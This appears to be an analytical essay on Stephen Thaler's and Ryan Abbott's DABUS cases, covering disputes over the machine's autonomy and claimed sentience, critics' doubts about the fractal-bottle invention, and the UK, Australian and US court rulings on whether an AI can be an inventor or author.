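Techdirt thought this would be serious if Abbott had been misrepresenting his client's machine to courts and patent offices. But Abbott's definition predates his comments to *Wired*. In his 2019 article "Everything Is Obvious", he wrote that "autonomously" refers to the machine, rather than a person, meeting the criteria for inventorship. A person can switch a machine on and give it a task without doing any of the inventing. By this definition, a machine could be autonomous whether it got a one-line prompt or no prompt at all.

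Abbott and his client Thaler still disagree about how much human direction AI needs. Abbott wrote in 2016 that computers need some human input to produce anything creative, and in July 2023 he told the Senate that AI "does not innovate without being told to innovate". Two months earlier, Thaler had told IPWatchdog that DABUS had "no clearcut goals". If Thaler is right, DABUS is an exception to Abbott's general claim.

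Each account has a disadvantage in court. Under Abbott's, the case matters to everyone who uses an image generator, but a court may ask why the person who typed the prompt isn't the author. Under Thaler's, there is no such person, but the case is about one unusual machine. The copyright dispute was at first decided on Thaler's account. Kyle Mitchell points out in *Exactly Wrong AI Copyright* (2023) that the court accepted the machine's full autonomy because Thaler insisted on it, so nobody argued the point. The petition to the Supreme Court two years later, which IPWatchdog quotes, was closer to Abbott's account, because a work without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" could still have been made from a person's prompt.

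Accounts also conflict on whether Thaler told DABUS to invent anything. *Wired* reported, in a passage that Techdirt reproduces, that Thaler "directed DABUS to create two inventions" after Abbott approached him in 2018. In 2019, Abbott said that DABUS had received only general training in basic concepts, which is closer to what Thaler told Weber.

*Wired* may have been loosely describing a search of DABUS's stored ideas. But Abbott accepts that picking one solution out of many can make someone an inventor, so a person who picked an idea from such a search could be its inventor. His claim that DABUS itself identified the idea as novel avoids this problem, if true. The later filings also make a fallback argument, that Thaler was the inventor because he caused the inventions. This is easier to believe if he gave DABUS directions than if he left it to generate ideas on its own.

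### Where the separation was incomplete

Abbott kept sentience out of his argument, but it still appeared in the project. The inventor named on the forms was a machine whose full name ends in "Unified Sentience". The Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* page refers readers to Thaler's paper on sentient artificial general intelligence for details of how DABUS "functions and invents". A sceptic checking whether the machine had really done the inventing would therefore find the explanation mixed up with a theory of machine feeling. The title "I Think, Therefore I Invent" also alludes to Descartes, although Abbott says in the article that it doesn't matter whether computers think.

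Abbott told WIPO in 2020 that granting rights to machines "would not make sense". In a December 2019 article for *WIPO Magazine*, he wrote that AI systems "lack both legal and moral rights". In intellectual property law, "moral rights" usually means things like the right to credit, so he wasn't necessarily judging whether a machine could suffer.

Abbott has said less about machine consciousness. He told the patent office that whether AI thinks, or has something analogous to consciousness, "should be irrelevant" to who counts as an inventor. In a footnote to the 2016 article, he calls the question a fascinating topic that deserves its own treatise. In October 2021 he and Thaler appeared on the law firm Mintz's podcast *Can Our Creations Also Create?* (2021), where the topics included the development of consciousness in AI systems and whether DABUS cried when Bambi's mother was shot. His 2023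 answers to the Senate don't mention sentience. Abbott is not known to have publicly affirmed or denied that DABUS is sentient.

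## How critics used the sentience claims, and what the courts decided

Abbott left sentience out of his legal argument, but critics of the cases used Thaler's beliefs about it to question whether DABUS had invented anything, why Thaler was suing, and what he and Abbott wanted patent law to become. The judges mostly decided the cases without discussing any of this.

### Asking for evidence

In August 2019, the month of the first news stories, Rose Hughes looked for evidence that DABUS could do what its backers said. In *The first AI inventor*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, she described what she found on the Imagination Engines website, including neural networks with "near-death experiences" and a stream of consciousness, and a "master equation" for predicting the rhythm of idea generation. The near-death experiences presumably refer to the networks that Thaler destroyed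 to see what they would output, but Hughes could easily have wondered which of the website's phrases described a mechanism and which expressed a belief.

Her main complaint was that Thaler hadn't published results on the standard tests that a major machine learning conference would demand. If his equation made quantitative predictions, she expected to see evidence that they were right. She accepted that the inventions might be evidence, but noticed that both relied on fractals even though they came from unrelated fields. She also couldn't find out whether DABUS had given the patent attorneys words, pictures or something else. She suggested postponing the legal debate until the evidence came out.

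This was a reasonable request, because someone who makes one extravagant claim without evidence gives us a reason to check the others. But Thaler could be wrong that DABUS has feelings and still be right that it came up with the container. The legal debate also may not have had to wait. A court can decide whether the law would allow a machine inventor by assuming that one exists, although this leaves open whether one does.

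Hughes also thought that Thaler's claim to own the inventions undermined his claim that DABUS had made them. She compared DABUS to the VelocImmune mouse, which the drug company Regeneron engineered to produce antibodies suitable for treating people. Nobody names the mouse as the inventor of an antibody. In her view, whoever invents a tool like this also invents what it produces. That view fits badly with the American test of conception, since the people who engineered the mouse had no particular antibody in mind. Abbott can also answer that the mouse fails his test, since a person whose body happened to make a useful antibody wouldn't be an inventor either.

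The mouse example does show that sentience has little to do with inventing, since mice almost certainly have feelings but nobody proposes naming them as inventors on patent applications.

### The fractal bottle

Some of what Hughes wanted came out in Thaler's 2021 paper, which included DABUS's output for the container. This is the string of words that begins "food drink in fractal bottle" and ends "convenience pleasure". The published patent abstract has a good deal more in it:

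| Feature | DABUS's words | Patent abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Container for food or drink | Yes | Yes |
| Fractal shape | "fractal bottle" | A wall with a fractal profile |
| Better heat transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Larger surface area | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Wall of even thickness | No | Yes |
| Pits on one side that are bulges on the other | No | Yes |
| Containers that lock together | No | Yes |
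| Better grip | No | Yes |

So DABUS's words include the idea of using a fractal shape to move heat faster, but they don't describe the shape of the wall. They also don't mention the locking or the grip, unless "convenience" covers those.

Mark Summerfield asked on Patentology who had filled these gaps. A patent attorney would need to know what a fractal bottle is, how the fractal should increase the surface area, and whether this always speeds up heat transfer. Summerfield argued that if Thaler worked out the answers after reading the output, then he is the inventor, just as someone would be who got an idea from something they happened to see in nature.

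The law scholar Alexandra George and the AI researcher Toby Walsh found human contributions at earlier stages too. In *Can AI invent?* (2022), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they write that Thaler gave DABUS a fairly small set of basic concepts, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". These starting concepts may explain the coincidence that Hughes noticed. A human "mentor" then rewarded promising combinations and cut off the others. Thaler himself had written that the container formed "largely through generative learning involving reward signalling by a mentor". A person also had to interpret the output. George and Walsh conclude that DABUS was probably a tool, or at a stretch a joint inventor with Thaler.

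The choice of concepts is the weakest of these points, because Abbott's comparison with teachers answers it. Someone who taught an engineer the word "fractal" didn't invent the engineer's bottle. The mentoring is a more serious problem, because Thaler said in a statement filed with the UK applications that "the machine rather than a person identified the novelty and salience" of the invention. That is hard to reconcile with a mentor who rewarded the concepts that mattered to people. Both could be true if the mentor only taught DABUS what people generally care about, well before it came up with the bottle, but no court has examined Thaler about this.

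Thaler responded to the gap between output and patent by arguing that anyone skilled in the field could have put DABUS's output into practice. If so, the conception was already complete, and the people who wrote the application added only routine detail. But in the passage that George and Walsh quote from his paper, he says that the mentor could readily understand the output through "accumulated experience" with DABUS, which an ordinary packaging engineer wouldn't have had. In Thaler's favour, the output also included a graph of linked concepts, so the string of words may not be all that DABUS contributed.

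This objection doesn't depend on whether DABUS has feelings. Even if it felt pleasure when it linked the bottle to faster heat transfer, its words would still contain nothing about pits, bulges or grip. The objection would disappear if a machine had written the whole abstract unaided, even if that machine felt nothing.

George and Walsh tried something a little like this with Jurassic, a language model from AI21 Labs. They gave it a description of Thaler's container, followed by the opening words of a sentence about a second invention, and ran it 25 times. The best result described rubber gloves with a fractal gripping pattern. They searched the US patent database and found no application since 1976 with both "glove" and "fractal" in its abstract or claims. The text read much more like a patent than DABUS's output did. But the prompt was full of references to Thaler's fractals, and George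 and Walsh picked the best of 25 attempts, so people contributed a good deal here too.

### Does Thaler's motive matter?

Mike Masnick of Techdirt called Thaler's cases a marketing campaign and an abuse of the judicial system in 2023, after reading Thaler's remarks to *Wired* about publicizing DABUS's sentience.

The cases raised a real legal question, whereas bringing a meritless case just to get attention would be an abuse. People who bring test cases usually want publicity for them. A court deciding what "inventor" means in a statute should reach the same answer whether the applicant wants a patent, an audience or both.

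Thaler's motive does matter when judging his evidence. Someone who wants people to believe that his machine is a conscious creator has a reason to play down his own part in inventing the container. That makes the question about the fractal bottle more pressing, but doesn't answer it.

Summerfield worried about the choice of Thaler as the campaign's representative. After reading Weber's profile, he suspected that some of Thaler's beliefs about his machines didn't come from objective scientific evaluation. He thought the campaign was bound to lose in one country after another, and that Thaler would take each loss as further proof that the world refused to recognize what his machines could do. His criticism of the campaign's judgment has some force, because a company with good records of what its engineers did and didn't do would have been a more convincing applicant. But by Abbott's account,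 companies weren't willing. Thaler was probably more willing than most to give up the credit for an invention because of his convictions about his machines, which also made him easier to doubt.

Matthew Sag, the copyright professor who told *Wired* that DABUS wasn't sentient, also questioned whether the campaign was necessary. "We don't need AI inventors to patent the outcomes of emergent processes," he said, according to Techdirt. If the law lets applicants name a human as the inventor whenever an AI produces something patentable, companies keep their incentive to use AI and nobody has to name a machine. The later German and Swiss rulings took roughly this approach.

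Sag's solution is a better reply to Abbott than any argument about sentience, because Abbott would get most of what he wants. But Abbott's argument is about inventions where no human did enough to qualify as an inventor, so Sag's solution works only if courts accept quite a small human contribution.

### The posthumanist cause

Blaszczyk objects to the cases on grounds of legal theory. He describes the lawsuits as advancing "the post humanist cause", meaning roughly that humans should lose their central place in the law, and introduces them with several of Thaler's remarks about sentience. He argues from legal doctrine that conception is a mental act, complete only when the idea is so clear in the inventor's mind that ordinary skill is enough to carry it out.

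He also argues that the law should stay this way. He concedes that the lone genius inventor is largely a myth, since inventions often come from groups. But he thinks the myth connects patents to human welfare and makes them look legitimate. If a machine takes the inventor's place, the public may see patents only as business monopolies. He adds that giving a commodity the status of a human also reduces humans to commodities.

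The posthumanist label fits Thaler, who talks about speciesism and a new species. It fits Abbott much less well, because he opposes rights for machines and justifies patents by their benefits to people. But the worry about legitimacy applies to his proposal too, because the law would still list a machine where the public expects a person, whatever his reasons. Blaszczyk's case rests mostly on history and political theory, though whether the public cares that much about the name on a patent is an empirical question.

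Ursula Smartt, a law professor who favours reform, took the sentience claim more literally. In *Can robots have feelings?* (2024), she infers from DABUS's full name that Thaler thinks it is sentient, and asks whether, if so, it should have moral status. She suggests that the South African patent may point to legal personhood for DABUS. But Thaler owns that patent, and as Jocelyn Bosse points out in IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), South Africa doesn't examine inventorship claims in applications of this kind.

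Smartt also writes that the UK Supreme Court's judgment highlights a patent system designed around human inventors "who are sentient". This is her own interpretation, as the court required an inventor to be human but didn't discuss sentience.

### What the courts took as given

The UK Supreme Court never saw the evidence that Hughes had asked for. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, Lord Kitchin (2023) wrote that the patent office could not challenge Thaler's factual claims, and that whether DABUS had produced the inventions had "never been investigated". The court assumed that it had, and considered only what the Patents Act 1977 means by an inventor. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and Kitchin held that this must be a natural person. He left it to others to decide whether the law should change.

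Kitchin rejected the argument that Thaler owned the inventions by accession, because DABUS had supposedly produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to make them work, not physical property like a calf. Thaler's lawyers also argued that he was the first person to possess the inventions, but under the Act, only the inventor or someone claiming through the inventor can get a patent. Since DABUS wasn't an inventor in law, Thaler had nobody to claim through. Proof that DABUS had feelings wouldn't have helped him, because DABUS still wouldn't have been a person.

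Thaler had come closer to winning in the Court of Appeal in 2021. Lord Justice Birss agreed that a machine can't be an inventor, but he would have let the applications proceed. Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was, and Birss thought the patent office had no power to demand more. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning before the Supreme Court, which rejected it.

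The Full Court in Australia also assumed DABUS's part in the inventions when it ruled against Thaler in 2022. It held that an inventor must be a natural person and, in Smartt's summary, that a patent must reward human ingenuity. It did not decide whether the fractal bottle had a human inventor, because neither side had explored that question. These rulings therefore do not settle the doubts about the bottle.

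### Machines and minds

American judges came a little closer to discussing minds. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark (2022) began by saying that the case might seem to require an inquiry into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. He said the Federal Circuit didn't need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", because the wording of the Patent Act settled the case. The court accepted Thaler's account of the facts because the patent office hadn't challenged it. The word "sentience" doesn't appear in Stark's opinion, which gives DABUS's name as ending in "Unified Science".

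The question of minds still came up briefly, because US patent law requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor, and Thaler had signed this statement on DABUS's behalf. Stark declined to decide whether an AI can form beliefs, but noted that the record contained no evidence that one could. Better evidence that DABUS was sentient probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. In a footnote, Stark cited an earlier ruling that "individual" in a statute refers to humans and not to animals, even though many animals are sentient.

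Stark also rejected the argument Abbott based on Congress's replacement of the "flash of genius" test. He answered that the new rule concerns whether an invention is obvious and has no bearing on who can be an inventor.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was blunter in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the copyright case over the Creativity Machine's picture. Judge Millett (2025) wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." On its face, this contradicts what Thaler has argued for decades, and the court cited no evidence for it.

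But the sentence has a small role in the decision. The Copyright Act defines a joint work partly by its authors' intentions, and Millett treated this as one of seven signs that Congress meant authors to be human. The others include the Act's references to authors' lifespans, heirs, nationalities and signatures. She said that none of the signs was necessary for authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, were authors even when the law didn't let them own copyrights. If a machine had a mind, the six signs other than intention would still apply.

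Thaler disputed some of the other signs. *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*, an article from the American think tank AEI, reports his argument that machines do have lifespans, since his own computers typically decline within five to ten years. He also said that DABUS has a "neural fingerprint" more sophisticated than a signature. Even if he is right, the court's reading of the Act as a whole would stand. Blaszczyk welcomed the decision in a post for the Kluwer Copyright Blog but expected it to have little practical effect.

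### Thaler names himself

Lord Kitchin had said that the British case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool. The patent office's barrister had told him at the hearing that the office wouldn't have objected to a form that simply named Thaler. Two days after the Supreme Court's judgment, Thaler filed such a form in a related application, but the papers he attached still said that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously.

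The patent office rejected the form, and its hearing officer pointed to clear evidence on file that Thaler had never believed he was the inventor. Thaler appealed to the High Court, where Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge, dismissed the appeal on narrower grounds (*Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, 2025). Tappin accepted that Thaler might have changed his mind since the earlier forms, so he looked only at the material filed with the new one, and found that it was enough to make the claim "obviously defective". He compared the claim to that of an employer who names himself as an inventor while stating that an employee, Dr X, devised the invention.

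Thaler said that his view of the facts hadn't changed, but that the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. Tappin didn't find this logical, because the Supreme Court had said nothing new about what makes a human an inventor. Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, suggested that a person might qualify as the inventor by owning the AI, training it, causing it to produce the invention, or being the first to see the value of its output. Tappin declined to decide how much a person must contribute.

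Thaler also complained that he was worse off for being open about DABUS, because an applicant who kept quiet about using AI would have faced no objection. Tappin called this "no doubt correct" and suggested that a disclosure rule might be worth considering, but said it wasn't his job to make one. On IPKat, Bosse described Thaler as the victim of his own honesty.

That is partly fair, but Thaler could have been honest and still had a better case. He had already written about a mentor who rewarded promising concepts and made sense of the output. If he had told the patent office this, Tappin might have had to decide whether Thaler was an inventor. Doing so would also have weakened the claim that DABUS did everything itself, which was the point of the test case.

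### What AI has done since

Even if the doubts about the 2018 bottle are justified, AI may still be able to invent. George and Walsh also describe a more impressive result. In 2020, MIT researchers reported using a deep neural network to identify halicin, a powerful new antibiotic. Other scientists had previously investigated the molecule as a possible diabetes drug. It appears to kill many resistant bacteria by a process that was new to medicine.

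The discovery of halicin doesn't depend on whether the network has feelings. MIT's patent application lists five human inventors and not the AI, so halicin doesn't test Abbott's argument. But the researchers got a specific molecule from the network, which is much more to work with than the few words DABUS produced about a fractal bottle.
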